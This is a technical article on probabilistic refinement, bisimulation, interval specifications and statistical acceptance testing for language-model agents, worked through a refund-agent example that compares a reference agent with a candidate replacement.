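# Probabilistic refinement and statistical acceptance tests for language-model agents

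## Why a sampled output needs a probabilistic standard of correctness

A language-model agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and acts on the results, for example by looking up a record, sending a message or moving money. The model draws each output at random from a range of possibilities, so two runs on the same request can end differently, and one good run does not show that the agent is correct. Anyone deciding whether to accept an agent must specify which behaviours are permissible and how often, then run the agent enough times to judge whether it complies. Probabilistic refinement is a theory of what it means to comply with such a specification. An implementation refines a specification when the specification allows all of the implementation's behaviours and the probabilities with which they occur. Statistical acceptance testing uses a number of sampled runs to reach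 a verdict on compliance with a known risk of error.

For example, an online shop might use an agent that handles each refund request in five calls. A call is one invocation of the model, including its input and its sampled output. The agent classifies the customer's message, picks the order to look up, checks the order against the refund policy, decides what to do, and writes the reply. At the decision call, it can pay the correct amount, escalate the case to a human employee, or pay a wrong amount. The shop already has an agent it trusts, the reference agent, and treats that agent's behaviour as correct. On eligible requests, the reference agent pays correctly with probability 0.95, escalates with probability 0.05, and never pays a wrong amount. A candidate replacement pays correctly with probability 0.93, escalates with probability 0.065, and pays a wrong amount with probability 0.005.

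### From a distribution over outputs to a distribution over traces

A language model produces text in small units called tokens. It computes a probability for each possible next token, including a special end token, and the software draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) accordingly defines a language model as a probability distribution over complete strings, which factors from left to right. For an input *x* and an output *y* of *n* tokens, this gives

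$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})\; p(\text{end} \mid x, y).$$

Suppose the candidate's decision call outputs either "escalate" or "pay" followed by an amount. It starts with "pay" with probability 0.935 and then gives the correct amount with probability 0.9947, so the probability of a correct payment is 0.93. The probability of a wrong payment is 0.935 × 0.0053, or about 0.005. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) points out that, under the usual definition, some sets of next-token probabilities assign part of the total probability to infinite strings that never reach the end token. A cap on output length prevents this in a practical agent.

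An agent feeds its sampled outputs back into the model. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) represents a run as one sequence that starts with the initial prompt and then alternates between model and tool responses. Each model call takes the whole sequence so far as input, so one different token early in the run changes the distributions from which all later tokens come. In the paper's experiments with coding agents, two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of tokens and went on to use different solution strategies.

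Judging a refund requires only the observable events in that long sequence, such as "order found", "€40 paid" and "reply sent". This shorter sequence is called a trace. Once the behaviour of customers and tools is fixed, the agent assigns a probability to every trace, just as the model does to every string. If the other four calls always worked correctly, the reference agent would produce two kinds of trace on eligible requests, with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, and the candidate would produce three.

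### What goes wrong with an expected answer

A conventional software test fixes an input and an expected output. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains that when outputs are random, a test can pass in one run and fail in the next although nobody has changed the system, much like a "flaky" test in ordinary software. On a test that expects a correct payment, the reference agent passes in 95% of runs and the candidate in 93%. A pass is therefore only about 1.02 times as likely with the reference agent as with the candidate, so it provides almost no evidence about which agent is running.

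Comparing the text itself is an even worse test. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports an experiment that collected 1,000 completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from one open-weight model. The sampling temperature was 0, which makes the model always choose the most probable token. The completions still included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both of which are true. An exact-match test against any one of the 80 texts would have failed at least 92% of the runs.

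One could try to remove the variation instead. Thinking Machines traced it to server load. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. With arithmetic that does not depend on batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical, but in a speed test on a smaller model the deterministic version took 42 seconds and the default took 26. The experiments in *Dating the Model* (2026) also produced identical outputs across runs, as long as the date in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the input) stayed the same.

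That condition limits what determinism can do for the shop, because a deterministic refund agent is only sure to repeat its answer when the input is exactly the same, and a new date or different wording makes a new input. The shop wants to know how often the agent will pay a wrong amount over its operational profile, the distribution of requests and conditions it meets in use. This is a probability whether or not the model samples. Switching sampling off can also make an agent worse. DeepSWE-preview, one of the coding models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0, with the same surrounding program.

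Their results also show that an agent can solve a task on some attempts and fail it on others. In another configuration, the same model solved 34.4% of tasks on an average single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. These figures would be equal if each task had a fixed outcome, so many tasks must have a success probability between 0 and 1. A standard that specifies only the expected answer cannot express that probability.

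### Labels

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that differences between executions matter only when they affect properties relevant to the process, and that a company can control those properties without making every model call technically deterministic. A label is the category a tester gives an output or a state in order to judge it. "We have refunded €40 to your card" and "Your €40 is on its way back to you" are different strings that can both carry the label "correct refund". The Feynman completions also share a label if the tester checks only whether the birthplace is correct.

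The benchmark *τ-bench* (2024) labels customer-service runs in much this way. Its retail agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to read and change an orders database. When the conversation ends, a program scores the run from the state of the database and the agent's messages to the customer. The designers wrote the customer's instructions so that only one outcome is possible, which makes the label easy to assign. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) chose the benchmark partly because comparing the database with a target state does not depend on a grader's opinion.

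Labels discard information, and the tester has to choose which information to discard. For example, if an agent opens another customer's order before paying the right customer the right amount, the final balance is the same as if it had never opened that order. A shop that cares about privacy therefore also needs a label for opening the wrong order.

### Labelled Markov chains

*A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) defines a labelled Markov chain as a set of states, one initial state, a labelling of the states, and for each state a probability distribution over the next state. The next state depends only on the present state. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and its trace is the sequence of labels along it. In the reference agent's chain, the state "eligible order" leads to "correct refund" with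 probability 0.95 and to "escalated" with probability 0.05. In the candidate's chain, it can also lead to "wrong amount", with probability 0.005.

Language models fit this definition in principle. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) proves that any autoregressive model with a finite context window (the text it can take as input) is equivalent to a Markov chain with finitely many states, one for each text that fits in the window. But there are far too many states to enumerate. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of only 1,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible full windows. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) argues that most of these sequences are not language, and that the effective number of continuations per token is far smaller than the vocabulary. Even ten continuations per token would leave more than 10^1,003 states.

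Testers therefore work with a few merged states. "Eligible order", for example, covers both polite and furious customers. If the agent treats them differently, the next step no longer depends on the merged state alone, and the small chain is only an approximation. Merging loses no relevant information if the combined states are probabilistically bisimilar, meaning they have the same labels and the same probabilities of moving to each merged state.

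### Total variation distance

With common labels in place, the two decision calls become two short lists of probabilities.

| Label at the decision call | Reference agent | Candidate | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refund | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Escalated | 0.05 | 0.065 | 0.015 |
| Wrong amount | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The total variation distance between two distributions *P* and *Q* is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event, where an event *A* is any set of labels. For a finite list of labels it equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

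$$d(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell} |P(\ell) - Q(\ell)|.$$

Here that is ½ × (0.02 + 0.015 + 0.005) = 0.02. The two agents' probabilities differ most on the event "correct refund" and, equally, on its opposite, "escalated or wrong amount", which has probability 0.05 for the reference agent and 0.07 for the candidate. The sum is halved because any probability that leaves one label arrives at another, so the plain sum counts it twice. Spork and colleagues use the plain sum, which they call the L1 distance, and it is 0.04 for these two agents.

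This distance means that, over 1,000 eligible requests, the expected number of cases in any category or combination of categories differs between the two agents by at most 20. A specification can therefore state its tolerance, ε, as a maximum distance. The distance depends heavily on the labels. If one agent opened every reply with "Hello" and the other with "Dear customer", the distance between the texts of their replies would be 1, the largest possible value.

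The distance also doesn't measure how bad a difference is. A second candidate that paid correctly with probability 0.93 and escalated everything else would be at the same distance, 0.02, from the reference agent but would never pay a wrong amount. Most shops would much prefer it to the first, so they would want a bound θ on wrong payments in addition to the tolerance.

### Sampling, outside choices and finite tests

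The probabilities in the table describe sampling by the model. This randomness belongs to the agent, and more testing measures it without reducing it.

Customers and tools introduce choices that may have no known probability. For example, a customer with ten faulty items can claim them in one request or in ten. The agent's design does not determine which, and the shop may not know how many customers will do each. If the ten decisions are independent and each carries the candidate's 0.005 chance of a wrong payment, the probability of at least one wrong payment is 0.005 for the single request and about 0.049 for the ten. The probability of failure therefore depends on what the customer does. A scheduler is a rule that settles every choice left without a probability in the model of the system. "Always claim items separately" is one scheduler and "always claim them together" is another. A cautious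 specification has to hold under every scheduler that the shop considers possible, including the least favourable. In work on testing probabilistic processes, Kwiatkowska and Norman distinguish probabilistic choice from external choice, which the environment makes, and from internal choice, which the process makes without any stated probability.

Benchmarks usually avoid the issue by giving the customer's behavior a probability distribution too. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) describes *τ-bench* as a decision process in which the database tools respond deterministically and only the customer's replies are random. Another language model, an early version of GPT-4 in the original benchmark, generates those replies. A success rate measured this way is a well-defined probability, but only for that simulated customer. Real customers who split their claims more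 often would produce a different success rate.

Server load can go in either class. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that batch size, GPU count and GPU version all change a model's responses, even when the software always picks the most probable token. A tester who spreads runs over ordinary working conditions can treat load as another random influence. Testing only in the evening, when traffic is low, in effect fixes a scheduler, and *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) warns that such a test can miss variation that appears only under heavier load.

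Finite testing adds uncertainty beyond the randomness of the agent itself. If the shop tries each agent on 100 eligible requests, it can expect 95 correct refunds from the reference agent and 93 from the candidate. But chance moves each count by two or three from one batch to the next, and the candidate comes out ahead in more than a fifth of such comparisons. About 61% of the time, the candidate's 100 runs contain no wrong payment. Results from larger tests also vary. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their configurations ten times on the same 500 software tasks, and each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. More runs reduce this uncertainty but never remove it. A test can still pass an agent that it should fail, or fail one that it should pass. The probabilities of these errors are called the wrong-acceptance risk (α) and the wrong-rejection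 risk (β), respectively.

### Earlier work on probabilistic systems

Most of this theory predates language models. Larsen and Skou (1989), in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing (Preliminary Report)*, extended Robin Milner's bisimulation to probabilistic processes. Deng and Feng (2017), in *Probabilistic bisimilarity as testing equivalence*, credit them with starting the study of this equivalence and its description in terms of tests. In the early 1990s Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson developed probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a language for statements such as "a violation occurs within 20 steps with probability at most 0.01". Checking such a statement exactly requires a complete model of the system. In 2002 Younes and Simmons, in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, gave a procedure that needs only sample runs and keeps the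 risks of wrong rejection (their α) and wrong acceptance (their β) below limits the user chooses. Their logic takes its probability operator from PCTL. Their approach is now called statistical model checking, which means deciding from sampled runs whether a temporal property, a statement about the order and timing of events, holds with at least a stated probability. Researchers have since applied these logics to agents. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and allow PCTL formulas in their definition of a safety property for an agent's plan. They name specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models preserved the meaning in only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language.

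## Exact probabilistic bisimulation and refinement

Before comparing two agents, the shop has to choose what an observer may see. In a labelled Markov chain, it makes this choice by labelling the states. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) treats a state's label as all the observable information at that state. Suppose the call that checks an order against the refund policy writes a short note, and the shop labels every note in the customer's favour "eligible". Then "The order is eligible for a refund" and "A refund is permitted on this order" are the same observation.

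However, the next call receives the note, not the label. The word "permitted" might lead a model to treat the refund as optional and escalate more often after the second sentence than after the first. The two sentences have the same meaning and label but can lead to different actions. Whether it is safe to treat them as one state depends on what the agent does next, and probabilistic bisimulation defines that condition exactly.

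### The definition, and a check by hand

Write *P*(*s*)(*C*) for the probability of moving in one step from state *s* to any state in the set *C*, and ℓ(*s*) for the label of *s*. An equivalence relation sorts the states into classes that do not overlap. It is a probabilistic bisimulation if any two states *s* and *t* in the same class satisfy

$$\ell(s)=\ell(t) \quad\text{and}\quad P(s)(C)=P(t)(C)\ \text{ for every class } C.$$

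Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation puts them in the same class. To compare two agents, we place their chains side by side as a single chain and check whether their initial states are bisimilar.

The following chain has six states. The two notes are the two sentences above, and the last two states repeat forever because the run is over.

| State | Label | Next state and probability |
|---|---|---|
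| Polite request | request | note 1: 0.7, note 2: 0.3 |
| Angry request | request | note 1: 0.2, note 2: 0.8 |
| Note 1 | eligible | refund: 0.95, escalation: 0.05 |
| Note 2 | eligible | refund: 0.95, escalation: 0.05 |
| Refund | correct refund | refund: 1 |
| Escalation | escalated | escalation: 1 |

Grouping the states by label gives four classes. Refund and escalation each form a class of their own. Both notes lead to a refund with probability 0.95 and to escalation with probability 0.05. The polite request moves to the class of notes with probability 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, and the angry request does so with probability 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. All the conditions hold, so the shop can merge the six states into four without changing the probability of any sequence of labels.

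If the agent instead escalates with probability 0.10 after note 2, the two notes no longer have the same escalation probability and must go into separate classes. The requests then need separate classes too, because the polite one leads to note 1 with probability 0.7 and the angry one with probability 0.2. No states can be merged any more. The agent now escalates with probability 0.065 for polite customers and 0.09 for angry ones, entirely because of a difference in wording that the labels hide. Splitting classes until no more splits are necessary also works on large chains, and software can do this efficiently.

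The definition has an equivalent form that will be useful for refinement. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) matches the probability leaving *s* with the probability leaving *t*, and requires every matched pair of next states to be in the same class. A matching of this probability is called a coupling. In the original chain, one coupling of the two requests matches note 1 with note 1 for 0.2 of the probability, note 1 with note 2 for 0.5, and note 2 with note 2 for 0.3. The first note then has a total of 0.7 on the polite side and 0.2 on the angry side, the same as in the chain.

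Bisimilar states satisfy the same state formulas of PCTL\*, as Spork and colleagues note. PCTL\* extends PCTL by allowing any combination of temporal conditions inside a probability statement, for example "with probability at least 0.99, the agent replies after every order it opens". Checking such a formula on the merged chain gives the same answer as checking it on the full one, and can be much faster. With the usual ways of combining processes, replacing a component with a bisimilar one also leaves the whole system bisimilar to the original. Gebler, Larsen and Tini (2016) stress in *Compositional Bisimulation Metric Reasoning with Probabilistic Process Calculi* that this is useful because small components are easier to study than one large system.

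### Equality of trace distributions

A weaker standard requires only that two agents produce every trace with the same probability. All bisimilar agents meet it, but so do some agents that are not bisimilar. Bian and Abate show this with two small processes, and the same construction works for refunds.

Two agents can produce the same traces with the same probabilities without being bisimilar. In the first agent, the policy check always ends in the same state, from which the decision call pays correctly with probability 0.95 and escalates with probability 0.05. In the second, the random choice happens during the policy check. With probability 0.95 the check writes a note that always leads the decision call to pay correctly, and with probability 0.05 it writes one that always leads it to escalate. Both notes have the label "checked", so both agents produce the trace "eligible, checked, correct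 refund" with probability 0.95 and "eligible, checked, escalated" with probability 0.05. They are not bisimilar because only the first agent has a "checked" state from which both outcomes are possible. Only the first agent satisfies the PCTL formula "with probability 1, the next state is one from which a correct refund follows with probability 0.95".

Suppose the shop adds a rule that repeats the decision call once whenever the call escalates a case. The first agent makes a fresh draw, so a case reaches an employee with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The second agent reads the same note and escalates again, so the probability stays at 0.05. The retry rule therefore affects the two agents very differently, even though nobody could distinguish them from logs of finished runs.

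If nobody intervenes during a run, equal trace distributions are enough for many purposes. Bian and Abate prove that two agents with equal trace distributions satisfy any time-limited property of a single run with equal probability, because such a property is a fixed set of traces. They also consider an observer who sees one trace and must guess which of two equally likely processes produced it. When the distributions are equal, the best guess is right half the time.

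When customers and tools make choices, the comparison is harder because an agent has one trace distribution for each scheduler. *Observing Branching Structure Through Probabilistic Contexts* (Lynch, Segala and Vaandrager, 2007) shows that placing such processes in a larger probabilistic system with global schedulers can reveal their branching structure. Trace distributions from isolated tests are therefore weak evidence about a component that the shop intends to embed in a larger system.

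### Refinement and interval specifications

Both equalities are too strict for judging the shop's candidate. Pedersen (2011), in *Specification theories for probabilistic systems*, points out that if "satisfies the specification" means "is equivalent to it", all implementations of a specification are equivalent to one another. The shop needs a candidate that stays within limits, not one that escalates exactly as often as the reference agent.

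Refinement works in one direction because an implementation need not do everything its specification allows. In *Specification and refinement of probabilistic processes*, Jonsson and Larsen (1991) allow for this by labelling each transition of a specification with a set of allowed probabilities. In an interval Markov chain, each set is an interval. The paper's satisfaction relation generalizes bisimulation.

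The shop might write three intervals for an eligible order: correct at least 0.92, escalated at most 0.08, and wrong amount at most 0.01.

| Label | Allowed | Reference agent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refund | 0.92 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Escalated | 0 to 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.065 |
| Wrong amount | 0 to 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 |

Both agents refine this specification. They are not bisimilar, because one never moves to "wrong amount" and the other does with probability 0.005. An agent that paid correctly with probability 0.92, escalated with probability 0.065 and paid wrongly with probability 0.015 would fail only the last line. The escalation limit is redundant, because if correct refunds have a probability of at least 0.92, all other outcomes together have a probability of at most 0.08.

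The comparison is this simple because the three outcomes have different labels. In general, an implementation state *p* satisfies a specification state *q* if the two have the same label and one can distribute the probability leaving *p* over the next states of *q* so that every total falls inside its interval. For each next state *p′* of the implementation, a function δ gives the share that counts towards each specification state *q′*, and the condition is

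$$\sum_{p'} P(p)(p')\;\delta(p')(q') \in I(q,q') \quad\text{for every } q',$$

where *I*(*q*, *q′*) is the interval on the transition from *q* to *q′*. A share may go only to a state that *p′* itself satisfies. As *Parametric Verification* (2019) explains, several implementation transitions can count towards one specified transition, and one can count towards several. Suppose the specification had two "escalated" states, for billing disputes and for damaged goods, each with a limit of 0.04. The candidate has a single "escalated" state with probability 0.065. If that state satisfies the requirements of both, half of its probability, 0.0325, can count towards each, and the candidate complies.

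Specifications can also refine one another, so a team can tighten a loose specification in stages and know that whatever satisfies the last stage satisfies the first. If the shop raised the minimum for correct refunds to 0.94, the new specification would refine the old. The reference agent would still satisfy it, but the candidate would not. In the most general sense, one specification refines another if every implementation of the first is also an implementation of the second. Pedersen reports that checking this is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst cases take time exponential in the size of the specification. A stricter relation, which compares the specifications state by state, implies the general one. The two relations agree for deterministic specifications, in which no state can lead to two different states with overlapping labels. The refund intervals are deterministic in this sense.

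If two departments each write their requirements for an agent as an interval Markov chain, there may be no single interval Markov chain whose implementations are exactly those that satisfy both, as *New results for constraint Markov chains* proves. *Constraint Markov Chains* avoids this problem by allowing general constraints on the whole distribution. Linear constraints are enough to combine requirements on one process, but running processes in parallel multiplies their probabilities, which requires polynomial constraints.

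Pedersen concedes that the practical case for general constraints is less obvious than for intervals, and that the main reason for them is this closure property. For a refund agent, though, a linear constraint can be natural. For example, no set of separate intervals can express the requirement that wrong payments be at most a tenth as frequent as escalations. The candidate meets this requirement, since its wrong-payment probability is 0.005 and a tenth of its escalation probability is 0.0065.

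### Open choices and guaranteed values

An interval Markov chain does not represent choices by customers or tools separately. Roberto Segala and Nancy Lynch developed probabilistic automata for systems with such choices. Each state of an automaton may have several transitions, and a scheduler picks among them. Each transition consists of an action and a probability distribution over next states.

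Simulation is the corresponding form of refinement. A specification state *t* simulates an implementation state *s* if, for every transition of *s*, *t* has a transition with the same action, and some coupling of the two resulting distributions pairs implementation states only with specification states that simulate them. Suppose the specification permits a normal mode, which refunds correctly with probability 0.95 and escalates with probability 0.05, and a cautious mode, where the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.20. An agent that always uses the cautious mode refines the specification, but the specification does not refine the agent. An agent that chooses between the modes with a fair coin before each decision refunds correctly with probability 0.875, which matches neither mode. Segala and Lynch's probabilistic simulation still accepts this agent, because it allows the specification to choose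 randomly among its own transitions. A weak version also ignores internal steps, so an agent could make an extra planning call and still comply.

Simulation preserves upper limits on bad events. If the specification pays a wrong amount with probability at most 0.01 under every scheduler, so does the implementation. Simulation does not ensure that anything useful happens, because an agent that stops after reading the request has no further transitions to match. Pedersen describes a similar case, in which a logical specification requires each sent message to arrive within five time units with probability at least 0.99. A protocol that loses each transmission with probability 0.1 and tries again satisfies this, since at least one of two attempts succeeds with probability 0.99. A process that never sends a message also satisfies it. Pedersen's abstract probabilistic automata address this by marking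 each transition as one the implementation must have or one it may have. A refund specification similarly needs a minimum probability for correct refunds and a maximum for wrong ones.

With open choices, bisimulation also no longer matches PCTL as closely. *Distribution-based Bisimulation and Bisimulation Metric in Probabilistic Automata* (2015) recalls that Segala's bisimulations separate some states that satisfy all the same PCTL formulas. *Bisimulations Meet PCTL Equivalences for Probabilistic Automata* (2011) defines looser bisimulations that match PCTL equivalence. A failed bisimulation check on an automaton therefore does not prove that the two agents differ on a property the shop could write in PCTL.

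Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan carried refinement over to probabilistic programs by comparing expected values. A function *f* gives every final outcome a non-negative value. The expression wp(*S*)(*f*) is the expected value that program *S* guarantees when all its open choices go the least favourable way. The letters stand for "weakest precondition", Edsger Dijkstra's term for the corresponding idea in ordinary programs. Program *Q* refines *S* if, from every starting state,

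$$\mathrm{wp}(S)(f) \le \mathrm{wp}(Q)(f) \quad\text{for every } f.$$

For example, let a correct refund be worth 1, an escalation 0.5 and a wrong payment 0. The worst distribution that the three refund intervals allow has 0.92 correct, 0.07 escalated and 0.01 wrong, so the specification guarantees an expected value of 0.92 + 0.035 = 0.955. The reference agent achieves 0.975 and the candidate 0.9625. The agent with a wrong-payment probability of 0.015 achieves only 0.9525 and is rejected, because an agent must reach the guaranteed value for every possible *f*. An agent therefore cannot make up for extra wrong payments with extra correct ones. For a single decision, this test gives the same verdicts as the interval check, because the allowed distributions form a convex set and any distribution outside it has, for some *f*, a lower expected value than every distribution inside.

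### Agents that satisfy the same contract

*A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) adapts design by contract, a software method in which each component has written conditions on its input and output. A layer around each model call checks these conditions. When an output fails, the layer sends the error messages back to the model and tries again, up to a set limit. The paper postulates that agents satisfying the same contracts are functionally equivalent with respect to those contracts, though they may still differ in their probability of success, their cost, and their capacity to satisfy more complex conditions.

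The qualification "with respect to those contracts" makes the claim defensible but rather weak. For example, a contract might require the agent either to escalate or to pay no more than the price of the order. An agent that pays €4 on every €40 claim satisfies it, and so does one that escalates every claim. The equivalence also ignores success probability, on which acceptance depends, so an agent that meets the contract in 99% of runs can count as equivalent to one that meets it in 60%. The paper offers neither a proof nor an experiment in which one such agent replaces another, and it lists formal verification as future work.

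The equivalence also doesn't justify exchanging one agent for another inside a larger system, because a later call may react to some feature of the text that the contract doesn't mention, as the decision call did with the two notes. Agreement on more conditions gives a stronger equivalence. Fatmi and colleagues describe the limiting case, a logic whose formulas take values between 0 and 1, where two states of a Markov chain that agree on every formula are bisimilar. A practical contract covers only a tiny part of what those formulas express.

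The software estimates the overall success probability by multiplying the pass rates of groups of checks as if they were independent, although Leoveanu-Condrei acknowledges that they may not be. With three groups that each pass in 90% of runs, the product is 0.729, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.90. Also, when the retries fail, the layer can return the model's raw output unchanged. In a refund agent, this could be the wrong payment that the contract was meant to prevent. It would be better to return a safe default, which the paper also allows, and for the shop the obvious default is to escalate.

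These contracts are useful for catching and repairing individual outputs. To use one as an acceptance standard, the shop could label each final output "pass" or "fail" and set a minimum probability for "pass". This gives an interval specification with two outcomes. Two agents that meet it both refine it, but they need not be equivalent.

### Choosing a relation, and the fragility of exact equality

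Exact bisimulation suits comparisons in which the probabilities are equal by construction. If developers rename a tool in the shop's logs but leave every model input unchanged, they can show that the old and new agents are bisimilar by pairing up their states. Exact bisimulation also suits merging states in a model before checking it. It does not suit replacing the language model, because there is no reason to expect two language models to choose each label with exactly the same probability. Trace equality has the same problem, and it makes sense only for runs that nobody interrupts or repeats.

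For a new model, refinement is the better standard. Intervals are easiest when the shop can state limits for each label and treats customer behaviour as random with known probabilities. If customers can choose how to act, for example by splitting one claim into ten, simulation against an automaton covers every choice. McIver and Morgan's relation fits best when the shop cares about the final outcome and wants guarantees that hold whatever value it later gives to each result.

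No test on samples could establish exact equality. Gebler and colleagues observe that the probabilities in such models come from measurements or requirements, and that a tiny error in either is enough to make two systems inequivalent. If the reference agent pays correctly with probability 0.95 and another agent with probability 0.950001, they are not bisimilar, and telling them apart would take an enormous number of runs. An interval leaves room for such errors. The candidate's 0.93 could fall by almost 0.01 before it violated the minimum, though an agent exactly at a limit would have no margin.

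How much a small change matters depends on how long the agent runs. Fatmi and colleagues use a distance that is 0 for bisimilar states and at most 1. In one of their examples, two processes both show heads forever. If one of them is given any chance ε > 0 of showing tails at each step, it will eventually do so with probability 1, so the distance jumps from 0 to 1 however small ε is. The distance is likewise 1 between an agent that never pays a wrong amount and one that does so once in a million requests, if both run forever, although the second agent has only about a 0.001 chance of making any wrong payment in its first 1,000 requests. In another example, two coins are tossed until each shows tails, one fair and the other with a probability of tails of 0.5 + ε. The distance is ε/(0.5 + ε), which is about 0.02 when ε is 0.01 and approaches zero as ε does.

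Fatmi and colleagues define robust bisimilarity to identify pairs that behave like the second example. Two states are robustly bisimilar if repeated coupling brings them to the same state with probability 1. The polite and angry requests in the original six-state chain meet this condition because a coupling can send both to the same final state within two steps. Changing one escalation probability from 0.05 to 0.050001 would end their exact equivalence but leave the distance between them tiny, so a relation with a small tolerance would still accept them.

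## Allowing a tolerance between two agents

The best-known relation with a small tolerance is ε-bisimulation, which Josée Desharnais, François Laviolette and Mathieu Tracol introduced in 2008. Related states must still have the same label, but their probabilities of moving to matching states may differ by up to ε at each step.

### ε-bisimulation

Let *R* be a set of pairs of states. For any set *A* of states, let *R*(*A*) be the set of all states that *R* pairs with a member of *A*. In the version that Spork and colleagues use, *R* is an ε-bisimulation if it pairs every state with itself, contains (*t*, *s*) whenever it contains (*s*, *t*), and satisfies for each of its pairs

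$$\ell(s)=\ell(t)\quad\text{and}\quad P(s)(A)\le P(t)(R(A))+\varepsilon\ \text{ for every set } A \text{ of states.}$$

The inequality means that if *s* moves into a set of states with some probability, *t* must move into the counterparts of those states with a probability at most ε lower. Because *R* contains each pair in both orders, the same requirement holds with *s* and *t* swapped. Setting ε to 0 gives exact bisimulation.

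To check the refund agents with ε = 0.02, we pair their two "eligible order" states and pair each final state with the one that has the same label. The largest shortfall is 0.02, which is the total variation distance. It occurs in correct refunds in one direction and in "escalated or wrong amount" in the other. The agents are therefore 0.02-bisimilar, but not ε-bisimilar for any smaller ε. For a single decision whose outcomes have different labels, the smallest ε that works is always the total variation distance.

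Spork and colleagues also give an equivalent condition. For each pair of states in *R*, it must be possible to match their transition probabilities so that the matched next states are also in *R* with probability at least 1 − ε. Here the best matching pairs correct refunds with probability 0.93 and escalations with probability 0.05, for a total of 0.98. In the remaining 0.02, the reference agent pays correctly while the candidate escalates (0.015) or pays a wrong amount (0.005). The definition does not restrict what happens in this unmatched part.

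ε-bisimulation measures closeness, not quality. An agent that always paid correctly would fail the check with ε = 0.02, because its probability of a correct refund is 0.05 higher than the reference agent's. A shop that would welcome such an agent should use a one-way standard such as intervals. The tolerance also applies to each step separately, so over several calls the probabilities of whole traces can differ by more than ε.

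### A weaker definition and its counterexample

Some papers use a looser relation, approximate probabilistic bisimulation with precision ε, or ε-APB. It compares probabilities only on closed sets, which contain every state that *R* pairs with any of their members. For every pair (*s*, *t*) in *R*, it requires

$$\ell(s)=\ell(t)\quad\text{and}\quad |P(s)(A)-P(t)(A)|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every closed set } A.$$

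Bian and Abate prove that this definition can relate two states that behave in opposite ways, even though it looks closer to the exact definition, where the closed sets are the classes and their unions. Their construction is easy to adapt to refunds.

Suppose the policy check can write any of 51 notes, numbered 0 to 50, all with the label "eligible". After note *k*, the decision call pays a wrong amount with probability *k*/50 and the correct amount otherwise. A careful agent always writes note 0, so it always pays correctly, while a careless agent always writes note 50 and always pays a wrong amount. Neither agent ever writes notes 1 to 49, but the model includes them as states.

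Suppose a relation pairs the two agents' starting states, and each note with the next. Neighbouring notes differ by 0.02 in their probability of a wrong payment, which the tolerance allows. A closed set that contains one note must also contain its neighbours, and so all 51 notes. Both agents move into this set with probability 1, so their probabilities differ by 0. The relation therefore satisfies every condition with ε = 0.02, although one agent is always right and the other always wrong. With enough notes, the same construction works for any ε above 0.

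ε-bisimulation rejects this pair. The careful agent moves to note 0 with probability 1, so the careless agent would have to move to a counterpart of note 0 with probability at least 0.98. It only ever moves to note 50, which can't be a counterpart because the two notes' probabilities of a wrong payment differ by 1.

ε-APB still has some value. According to a result that Spork and colleagues cite, related states satisfy the same ε-robust PCTL formulas. A formula is ε-robust if, at every state in the model, each of its parts either holds even with stricter probability thresholds or fails even with looser ones. In the model with 51 notes, "the payment is wrong with probability at least 0.5" is not robust, because note 25 satisfies it but would fail a threshold of 0.52. Whatever threshold the shop chooses, some note lies within 0.02 of it, so the result gives no protection on the question that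 matters most.

### Behavioural metrics

A behavioural metric gives every pair of states a distance instead of a yes or no. The usual construction starts from the Kantorovich distance. Given a distance *d* between individual states, the Kantorovich distance between two distributions π and π′ is

$$K(d)(\pi,\pi')=\min_{\omega}\sum_{u,v}\omega(u,v)\,d(u,v),$$

where ω ranges over all couplings of π and π′. Gebler and colleagues compare a coupling to a transport plan, which ships probability from π to π′. If moving a unit of probability from *u* to *v* costs *d*(*u*, *v*), then *K*(*d*) is the cost of the cheapest plan. When different labels are at distance 1, the cost for the two refund decisions is 0.02, because 0.02 of the probability has to move from "correct refund" to the other two labels.

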